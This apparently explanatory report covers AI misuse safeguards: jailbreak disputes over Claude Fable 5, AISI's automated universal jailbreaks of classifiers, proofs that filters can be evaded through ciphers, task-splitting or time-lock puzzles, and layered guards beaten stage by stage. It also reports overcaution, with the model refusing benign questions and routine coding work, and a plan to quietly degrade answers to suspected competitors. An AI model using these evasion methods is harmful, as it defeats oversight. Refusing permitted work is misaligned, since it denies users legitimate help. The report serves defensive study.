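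Disputes over newer models show why claims about jailbreaks need to state what counts as one. In June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its release, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote in September that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. That doesn't rule out less severe ones, and how strong the finding is depends on how hard people had looked.

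### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' safeguards by attacking them. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the better-protected one. According to Computer Weekly's account of the report, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models. The gains applied only to some kinds of harmful request, and AISI had found weaknesses in every system it tested.

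In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

AISI ran the attack from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries, and the repeated blocks would probably have gotten a standard account banned. Developing it took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI told both companies before publishing, and both have since built specific countermeasures.

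AISI identifies Anthropic's system by its record in the 2025 public challenge, so the result may not apply to the 2026 production system. It does show that an attacker could do more than people had managed in 3,700 hours of effort. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will stop such attacks and recommends monitoring traffic for suspicious patterns.

### Why no filter can judge every text correctly

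Tests can only sample the possible attacks. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) instead give three arguments that no filter that judges meaning could ever be perfect.

Language models write computer programs, and a filter may have to decide what a program would do. If some programs have a particular property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has that property. This result is Rice's theorem, from 1953, and problems of this kind are called undecidable.

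Suppose a program runs a calculation and deletes the user's files if the calculation ever finishes. To classify the program correctly, the filter has to determine whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every calculation.

The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also rules out only a filter that catches every harmful program without blocking any harmless ones. A filter could still catch every harmful program by blocking any program it can't fully analyse, if its operator accepted the false alarms.

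Some rule-based boundaries avoid the problem because they don't have to predict behaviour. If the operating system denies a program access to a folder, the program can't delete the files there, whether or not anyone could have predicted the attempt.

The second argument uses codes and applies to texts of limited length. Suppose the user can describe any reversible code and the main model can write its answer in it. A filter that reads only the answer and doesn't know the code can't tell an innocent text from a forbidden text in code. If the filter must also forbid coded versions of forbidden texts, it has to allow every text or none, because any text could be such a version.

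Glukhov and colleagues accept that this proof doesn't cover filters that can also read the request in which the user sets up the code. Anthropic's exchange classifier is one such filter. The attack also requires the main model to apply the code accurately, which current models often fail to do.

**Permitted pieces.** The third argument is that a filter that judges one conversation at a time cannot stop a user from splitting a forbidden task across separate conversations unless it also blocks the parts, which usually have innocent uses. Even if the filter allowed only two different answers, a user could have the main model spell out a forbidden text in ones and zeros, one digit per conversation. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight digits each, would take 16,000 conversations.

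This argument applies to fixed rules as much as to guard models, as the shop's two $450 refunds show.

The attack is useful only if the user knows how to combine the parts, so it is most dangerous when the parts are hard to make but easy to combine. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model will supply every letter of the alphabet, but anyone who could arrange the letters into a forbidden text would already have to know the text.

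### When the guard has less computing power than the model

A guard is usually much smaller than the model it protects, since running a second model of the same size would roughly double the cost. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this difference in size can allow attacks that no input filter can block.

The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The version they use asks for

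*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

Here *n* is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*, *r* is a random number, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Without the primes, a solver has to square *r*, take the remainder and repeat this *t* times. Each step needs the previous result, so adding computers doesn't help. Whoever made the puzzle knows *p* and *q* and can take a shortcut, replacing the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

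For example, suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so *n* = 77, with *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The slow method takes ten squarings. The shortcut divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2^4, or 16. With much larger numbers, the shortcut stays quick, while the slow method can take as long as the puzzle's maker chooses.

In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that the main model has time to solve and the guard does not. The locked request looks like random digits. The attacker uses those digits in place of the random choices that a text generator makes when it picks words, to produce an ordinary-looking message. The main model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. The guard cannot distinguish the message from harmless ones, so it could not block the message without blocking harmless ones too.

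The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Nobody can solve the puzzle much faster without the primes. Cryptographers believe this but have not proved it.
- The guard runs for significantly less time than the main model and can't read its internal activity.
- The main model actually recovers, solves and obeys hidden puzzles.

The third assumption is the furthest from practice. The theorem shows only that such a model can exist, not that any company's model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues admit that their model may be contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

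A second theorem covers filters that read both the request and the answer, including those with more computing power than the main model. It assumes that recognizing the harm in an answer is as hard as solving a puzzle. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that where harm is easy to recognize, an output filter is easy to build. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of clients. The harm in instructions for making a weapon is usually much easier to recognize.

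Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the main model can't ensure safety on their own. Their proof doesn't apply to Anthropic's linear probe, because the probe reads the main model's internal activity, but that doesn't guarantee that the probe catches everything.

### What the proofs imply in practice

A proof that some attack must exist doesn't show how long it takes to find, how much skill it needs or whether the resulting answer is any good. The arguments about programs and codes apply to both Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, but FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak costs at least 240 times as much to find for Fable 5 as for Grok 4.5. That difference comes from engineering, and it matters because many attackers have little money, time or expertise.

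The argument about permitted pieces is the closest to current practice. Kothamasu and colleagues got harmful tasks past agents and guard models by splitting each task into pieces. They needed a workable way to divide each task, but did not have to search for clever wording.

Ciphers and substitute words were among the most successful methods in Anthropic's public challenge. However, the main model often has to reassemble a hidden request before it can answer, and Cunningham and colleagues found that this frequently exposed the attack to a guard that read the answer as well as the prompt. A request hidden in a time-lock puzzle would probably be exposed in the same way. Current language models do most long calculations by writing out the steps, so a guard that saw those steps could read the request once the model had unlocked it. That protection would weaken if future models could do such calculations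 without writing them down.

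## Thresholds, false alarms and dual-use requests

No filter is perfect, so an operator uses the threshold to choose between missing more attacks and blocking more harmless requests. The choice is hardest for dual-use requests, which can serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. A guard can interpret such a request correctly and still have no way to determine the user's purpose.

### Setting the threshold

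If a guard's score *p* is an accurate probability of harm, the operator can weigh the two mistakes directly. Letting a request through costs *p* × *M* on average, where *M* is the damage from one harmful request. Blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *F* is the cost of turning away a harmless one. Blocking is cheaper whenever *p* is higher than

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a false refund claim costs the online shop $450, and wrongly refusing an honest customer costs it $50 in lost business. The shop should then block any claim whose probability of being false is above 50 / (450 + 50), or 0.10, which includes a claim that is eight times as likely to be honest as false. If an employee can sort out each blocked claim for $5, false alarms cost less and the best threshold falls to about 0.01.

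When the harm could be a biological attack, *M* is so large that the formula supports blocking requests that are almost certainly harmless. But few guards produce accurate probabilities, and nobody can estimate *M* reliably. A company can instead set a limit on false alarms and catch as many attacks as it can within that limit.

Sharma and colleagues did this for Anthropic's 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers. They let the classifiers raise the false positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The limit was a 5% false positive rate on single WildChat messages, and an increase of 5 percentage points on a test of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

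### Why most blocks are mistakes

Harmful requests are so rare on a large service that most of the requests even an accurate guard blocks are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A guard with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05% catches 95 of the 100. It also blocks about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless requests, so under 2% of its blocks are correct.

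The table compares this guard with two other settings of its threshold. All the rates are invented.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 20 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Medium | 95% | 0.05% | 5 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Low | 99% | 0.5% | 1 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 4,000 more harmless ones, or about 270 for each harmful request stopped. Moving from medium to low stops only four more harmful requests and blocks another 45,000 harmless ones, or more than 11,000 for each harmful request stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on *M* and *F*. It might be worthwhile if the harmful requests are for help with a nuclear weapon, but not if they are for a refund.

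At the medium setting, a blocked request is still more than 1,800 times as likely to be harmful as a randomly chosen one. The block is useful evidence, but an operator who closed an account after a single block would nearly always punish an innocent person. Waiting for several blocks helps less than it might seem, because a chemist whose ordinary work resembles weapons work will be blocked repeatedly.

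An average false positive rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. If chemistry questions made up 1% of the 10 million requests and drew all 5,000 false alarms, the guard would wrongly block 5% of those questions, a hundred times the average rate. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

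The 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, compared with the same main model without classifiers, on 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's chat service. The increase amounts to 19 conversations, so the figure is approximate. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model.

The rate of wrongful refusals varies with the subject matter. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improved method to a constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. This rate was far below the prototype's 44%, but more than four times the increase in refusals from the chemical-weapons classifiers.

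In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that their final system would have refused 0.05% of a month's queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They contrast this with the 0.38% from 2025, but the nearly eightfold drop doesn't reliably measure improvement because the two figures were calculated differently. The 2025 figure is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, measured on conversations. The 2026 figure counts every query the system would have refused, including any that deserved refusal. The main models were also different.

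Their own comparison of four systems shows the progress better. The first row is their version of the older pair of input and output classifiers.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older pair | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade screened by a small language model | 27.8% | 0.036% |
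| Final cascade screened by a linear probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

By this comparison, the final system cut refusals by about a third, and two of the intermediate systems refused even less. The paper's main advance is in reducing compute. The advertised 40-fold reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four. Compared with the older pair, the reduction is about 29-fold. If that pair also added around 23.7% to the compute needed to run its main model, the final system would add less than 1%.

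Most of the saving in compute came in two steps. The first cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, partly because of newer models and more efficient software. Its small screening model still processed everything and accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute. Replacing that model with a probe cut compute by another factor of eight.

A threshold's false alarm rate depends on the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. At the same thresholds, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic. An operator therefore has to measure false alarms on its own traffic.

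### A refused review and an accepted repair

Programmers constantly ask chatbots for help that an attacker could also use, while few people ask about nerve agents. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a model with exceptional hacking ability. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that sent risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

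Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. Luta Security's founder, Katie Moussouris, read their report at Anthropic's request and wrote the fullest public description of the method, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

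Kahn (2026) explains in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to locate weaknesses. A better guard could recognize paraphrases that keep a request's harmful meaning, but programmers routinely ask for code to be fixed. The guard can't block these requests as disguised attacks without also blocking people who only want their code fixed.

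The finding reached the government within two days of the release. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that the cyber abilities of every company's leading models were a concern.

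Accounts of the next day conflict. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details beyond a "national security threat".

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls. The order barred any foreign national from access, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

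### What the government feared

Just Security, a legal and policy publication, noted at the time that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. The public details come from leaks and officials' remarks. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

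Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. The claim came from one unnamed person, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a simpler explanation. He said that the government told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it a minor risk and refused to fix it. Sacks denied that the administration's earlier disputes with Anthropic over military use of its models played any part.

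The legal basis was uncertain too. Export control experts told Reuters that companies generally let people use AI models remotely rather than exporting them, and that the regulations don't cover remote use.

Foreign access and a weak guardrail are different concerns, though a jailbreak makes foreign access more dangerous. The public record doesn't show how much weight officials gave each.

### How serious the bypass was

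Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same evening, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would essentially stop new releases if the same standard applied to every company. It also said that thousands of hours of testing before launch, including work with the US government, had found no universal jailbreak.

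Anthropic later tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. This is good evidence that the reported output gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because Amazon's researchers had used known and planted flaws. The tests don't show whether the same request would have led Fable 5 to reveal flaws that no weaker model could find, which is closer to what the government had reason to worry about.

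Moussouris objected to calling the behaviour a bypass. She said defenders need a model that can repair a file, explain why the repair matters and write tests to confirm that it works. She argued that the requests succeeded because they were defensive, so removing the ability behind them would make the model worse at defence. She added that foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls don't cover, would soon match it anyway.

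Moussouris's assessment deserves weight because she had read the report and has long experience with disclosing software flaws. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the report, so the letter shows how much defenders valued the models, but it isn't a second review of the finding.

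The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. The 99% figure is evidence against the claim that the behaviour couldn't be fixed, at least for the wording Amazon used, but the extra false alarms support the prediction that a fix would weaken the model for defence.

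The new block may also achieve little in cases like Amazon's, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's test. Sending a request to a weaker model prevents only the harm that the weaker model can't cause.

### The safety margin

Anthropic attributes the refused code review to its **safety margin**, the range of probably harmless requests that it deliberately sets a classifier to block. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

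A margin makes small jailbreaks less useful. In the earlier example of the shop's guard, rewording a request lowered its score from 0.82 to 0.38. That is enough to pass a threshold of 0.5, but a guard with a threshold of 0.1 still blocks the request, and the customer has to find a wording that lowers the score much further. The drawback is that the lower threshold also blocks every harmless message that scores between 0.1 and 0.5.

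By the same reasoning, many jailbreaks will unlock only requests near the boundary, which were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic puts every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 in this group, separate from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and from universal jailbreaks.

In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
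|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
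| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise some techniques in the prohibited category, such as evading detection software, but judges that these help attackers far more. High-risk work is a normal part of a security professional's job, but Anthropic intends to keep blocking it until it can better limit access to known good users, for example through verified accounts.

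Some of these distinctions depend on facts outside the conversation, such as whether a company has authorized a penetration test or whether another model could find a particular flaw. The second fact can change whenever a competitor releases a better model. The classifier has to learn rough substitutes for such facts, such as how complex the code looks, and will make mistakes where those substitutes fail.

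Amazon's requests were close to the boundary between the two lowest-risk categories, benign and low-risk dual use. Repairing identified flaws is benign, and finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk dual use. A single request to fix code can involve both.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

The June dispute was partly about whether "jailbreak" should mean any successful bypass or only a dangerous one. Anthropic has since been drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

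Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the results:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- **Breadth:** on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker learn the technique?

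If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the model's output revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak technique was unreliable.

Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, because the draft assumes that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

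The technique in Amazon's finding needed little skill and almost anyone could have thought of it, but the finding would presumably be rated CJS-0 under the draft because weaker models matched everything in the report. Anthropic had an interest in that result when it proposed the scale, but the principle is reasonable, because blocking one model from giving out information that many others supply does little to stop an attacker.

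Measuring capability gain is the harder problem. A reviewer can compare models on the outputs in a report, but the score should reflect the most dangerous output the technique can produce, which may take weeks of testing to find. The draft also allows reviewers to raise the level when a jailbreak exploits a basic ability that will take a long time to patch. Moussouris believed nobody could fix the Fable 5 behaviour, and she treated this as a reason not to call it a bypass. Reviewers could use the scale to settle such a disagreement only if they first agreed on whether the output helped attackers.

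### What users lost

Complaints about Fable 5 began at launch. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a reporter describes asking it "What is protein?" the day after its release and being switched to the weaker model. A day later, the same question got a normal answer.

A separate safeguard caused more anger because users could not have noticed it. Anthropic had planned to quietly worsen Fable 5's answers to people who appeared to be developing competing models, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a backlash, it apologized and switched to a visible fallback, as Fortune (2026) reported. It also warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Visible mistakes are easier to correct because users can report the ones they notice.

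Programmers were still complaining about false alarms in July. *False Positives*, an article on the IT news site it-daily, describes developers whose routine tasks, such as searching for unused code, set off the fallback. The words "unsafe" and "hook" in a file could reportedly do so too, though both are ordinary programming terms and "unsafe" is a keyword in the Rust language. These are individual reports, not measurements, but they fit Karne's finding that guards react to alarming words in harmless requests.

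*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18%, the second-best score, to 55.56%, which put it in 94th place. The article attributes the drop to the safeguards. The size of such a drop depends partly on scoring, since a tester can count a blocked question as wrong or accept the weaker model's answer.

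On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap of about five points isn't an exact measure of how much diversion lowered the pass rate on them.

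In its June 12 statement, Anthropic cited users' complaints that the safeguards were too broad as a sign that they were strong. Broad safeguards do stop some attacks, but they can still miss others. The same model that switched a user to a weaker one over a question about protein also repaired the code it had refused to review.

### The biology update

Biology had the widest safety margin. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because its tests suggested that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

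Legitimate and harmful work overlap in biology, as they do in cybersecurity. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to list harmless uses in more detail. The company consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

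The improvement should mostly benefit clinicians and people asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

An 85% fall in fallbacks could come from a better classifier, a higher threshold, or both. A higher threshold would let more attacks through, but a better classifier wouldn't necessarily do so. Anthropic credits the better classifier, which is plausible because the classifier was retrained.

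Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no recall, attack success rate or results from testers trying to get past the new version. A useful comparison would run the same jailbreaks against the old and new classifiers, then let adaptive attackers try both. Without those results, readers can tell how much the update reduced false alarms but not whether, or by how much, it increased missed attacks.

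### Holding back new models

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, a choice it had rejected in June. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Amodei describes the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He also argues in the essay that whether people can misuse an AI system for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on its developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them.

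This pause is separate from another delay announced in the same essay, though news reports treated them as one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, to allow time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Better misuse classifiers would not address either problem.

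Anthropic could in principle have released the new models with an even wider safety margin, but a more capable model probably makes both kinds of error in the threshold formula more harmful. A missed attack can do more damage, and a blocked scientist or programmer loses more by being sent to a weaker model. A wider margin also wouldn't make the classifier better at telling attackers from legitimate users. In the quoted passage, Amodei doesn't say what recall or false positive rate would be good enough to end the pause.

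## Combining guard models, rules and monitoring

An operator whose guard model isn't accurate enough can add other safeguards. Some run further checks on the same conversation, while others check the account's history or the user's identity instead.

### When a second layer helps

A second layer is useful only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. If the system blocks a request whenever either layer flags it, the chance that an attack gets through is

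P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, the second misses 10% of the attacks that get past the first, so 1% of all attacks get through both. If both layers miss the same attacks, the second adds no protection and 10% get through.

The false alarms add up too. If each layer blocks 1% of harmless requests, the two together block up to 2%. An operator could instead block only requests that both layers flag. If the layers' errors are independent, this would cut false alarms to 0.01% but let 19% of attacks through.

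In practice, safety layers can be far from independent. In Karne's tests, Llama Guard 3 missed 6% of bluntly worded harmful requests but 93% of the softer-worded ones that got past the main model.

Layers are more likely to fail on different inputs if they use different information. Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's linear probe, which reads the main model's activations, with two classifiers that read text. They used Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two classifiers rank the same items. On attempted jailbreaks by hired attackers, the correlation was lower between the probe and the larger text classifier than between the two text classifiers. The researchers concluded that a probe and a text classifier make more independent errors than two text classifiers do.

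This evidence is indirect, because the measure reflects how all attempts are ranked, not just the missed ones. A more direct test supports the same conclusion. Combining the scores of the probe and the larger text classifier stopped more attacks than combining the scores of the two text classifiers, even though the second pair costs more to run. The researchers chose the weights for combining scores on the same data they used for the test, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should, but averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores equally worked nearly as well as the best weights.

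Combining Karne's probes with Qwen3Guard might help little against indirectly worded requests, because each caught at most about a quarter of those that the main model answered.

### Three checks against reworded jailbreaks

*GuardrailAgent* describes a defence with three checks. The system compares each request with about 2,400 known jailbreaks, then has a language model compare it with summaries of 30 papers on attack methods. If the request passes both, a third check compares the main model's answer with about 900 answers that earlier jailbreaks produced.

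The researchers had a language model repeatedly reword 1,440 jailbreaks to make them look less like known ones. The table compares results for the original and reworded versions.

| Stage reached | Original jailbreaks | Reworded jailbreaks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed the comparison with known jailbreaks | Not reported | 16.1% |
| Passed both checks on the request | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Succeeded | 4.9% | 1.4% |

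Rewording made the attacks less successful overall. The researchers suggest that removing the resemblance to known jailbreaks also removed some of what made them work. Consistent with this, about 71% of the original jailbreaks that passed both request checks succeeded, compared with 42% of the reworded ones (20 of 48). But a weaker attack isn't necessarily easier to detect, so this doesn't explain the drop from 6.9% to 3.3% at the request checks.

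The rewording also targeted only the first check. An attacker who learned whether each attempt had succeeded against the whole system could look for wordings that passed every check and still worked. The main model in this test, ChatGLM3-6B, was old and had weak protection of its own, which made the guard's effect easier to measure.

The check on answers added little. A separate test used only jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers from the main model. The request checks missed 13.7% of them, and the answer check caught 15.9% of those misses. Results were similar when Llama Guard 4 checked both requests and answers. It missed 40.8% of the requests, and its answer check caught 13.7% of those misses. If its two checks had been equally accurate and independent, the answer check would have caught about 59%. The shortfall could be because the guards have the same weaknesses on requests and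 answers, or because answers are harder for them to judge.

All three checks together took about 10 seconds and cost about $0.009 per request. The system flagged 1.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4.

### Designing layers for an attacker who adapts

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, found that an attacker can beat a layered system one stage at a time. Their attack succeeded 71% of the time against a system that had stopped every ordinary attack on the same set of requests. Even if layers fail independently on ordinary attacks, then, they may not stop someone who targets each layer in turn. The layers still helped somewhat, since ordinary attacks succeeded more often against the same main model without guards.

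The researchers recommend several changes to make such attacks harder:

- Make every refusal look the same, so that an attacker can't tell which layer blocked the request. The main model could write the refusal even when a classifier made the decision.
- Run every check even after one has blocked the request, so that the response time doesn't reveal where it stopped.
- Keep the guard models private, and don't offer close relatives of them as downloads or as separate moderation services.
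- Train the guards on private data or from an unreleased base model, so that attacks developed on public models are less likely to transfer.

These changes have drawbacks. If all refusals were identical, honest developers would lose the details that Anthropic now gives them about blocked requests. Running every check takes more computation than stopping early, and keeping a guard private makes it harder for outside researchers to find its faults.

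### Watching an account's traffic

A monitor that covers all of an account's traffic can detect an attack from its failed attempts, even if no single conversation is conclusive. Anthropic says its strategy for Fable 5 is to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and to monitor use so it can detect and shut down any that succeed.

AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers shows why monitoring matters. It cost only about $330 but took 660,000 queries. If the operator had suspended each account after 1,000 queries, the attacker would have needed 660 accounts. The cost of the attack would then depend mainly on how hard it was to open new accounts.

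However, suspension can also affect harmless users, some far more often than others. In the invented example in the section on thresholds, a guard wrongly blocked 0.05% of harmless requests overall but 5% of harmless chemistry questions. Suppose the operator suspends any account with three blocks in a month, and that false alarms are independent. A user who sends 1,000 ordinary requests in a month has about a 1.4% chance of suspension, while a chemist who asks 100 harmless chemistry questions has an 88% chance. A person could review each case before the suspension, but this takes time and requires someone to read the user's conversations.

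Monitoring also detects some misuse only after the model has answered. An attacker who needs just one dangerous answer still has it after the operator suspends the account. Monitoring is more useful against a long cyberattack, which the operator may be able to interrupt before it succeeds.

The main drawback is less privacy, because a company has to keep conversations to connect them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across sessions and accounts. Anthropic therefore introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5. The records also help it notice unusual activity when someone has stolen a customer's login details.

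Many business customers found this policy hard to accept, especially in regulated industries, where rules may limit who can see legal or financial information. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software scans recent traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. According to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

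This arrangement works well for a bank when the attacker is a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password. It would presumably work less well if the customer were the attacker, because the attacker would then receive the warning. Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without data retention, so for those customers it gave up the records it said were required for effective detection.

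### Retraining after a new attack

When a new jailbreak appears, the operator can train the guard on examples of it. *Rapid Response* (2024) set out three measures of such an update: how often the same attack still succeeds, how often unseen variants of it succeed, and how often the system refuses harmless requests. A guard that memorizes the examples could block the same attack but still miss the variants.

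For the Fable 5 classifier it retrained after Amazon's finding, Anthropic published a figure only for the first of these. The update took less than three weeks, and Fable 5 was offline during that time. An operator that keeps its service running remains exposed until the new guard is ready. Anthropic has since said it is creating a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and will start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them.

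An operator can also retrain a detector regularly without waiting for a report. Having people label every request would be far too expensive, so *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested a detector that labelled each week's requests itself, then used those labels to train its replacement. This worked because universal jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector's labels to stay almost identical to the true ones. But a detector could label a sudden, unfamiliar attack as harmless, and the replacement trained on that label could repeat the mistake.

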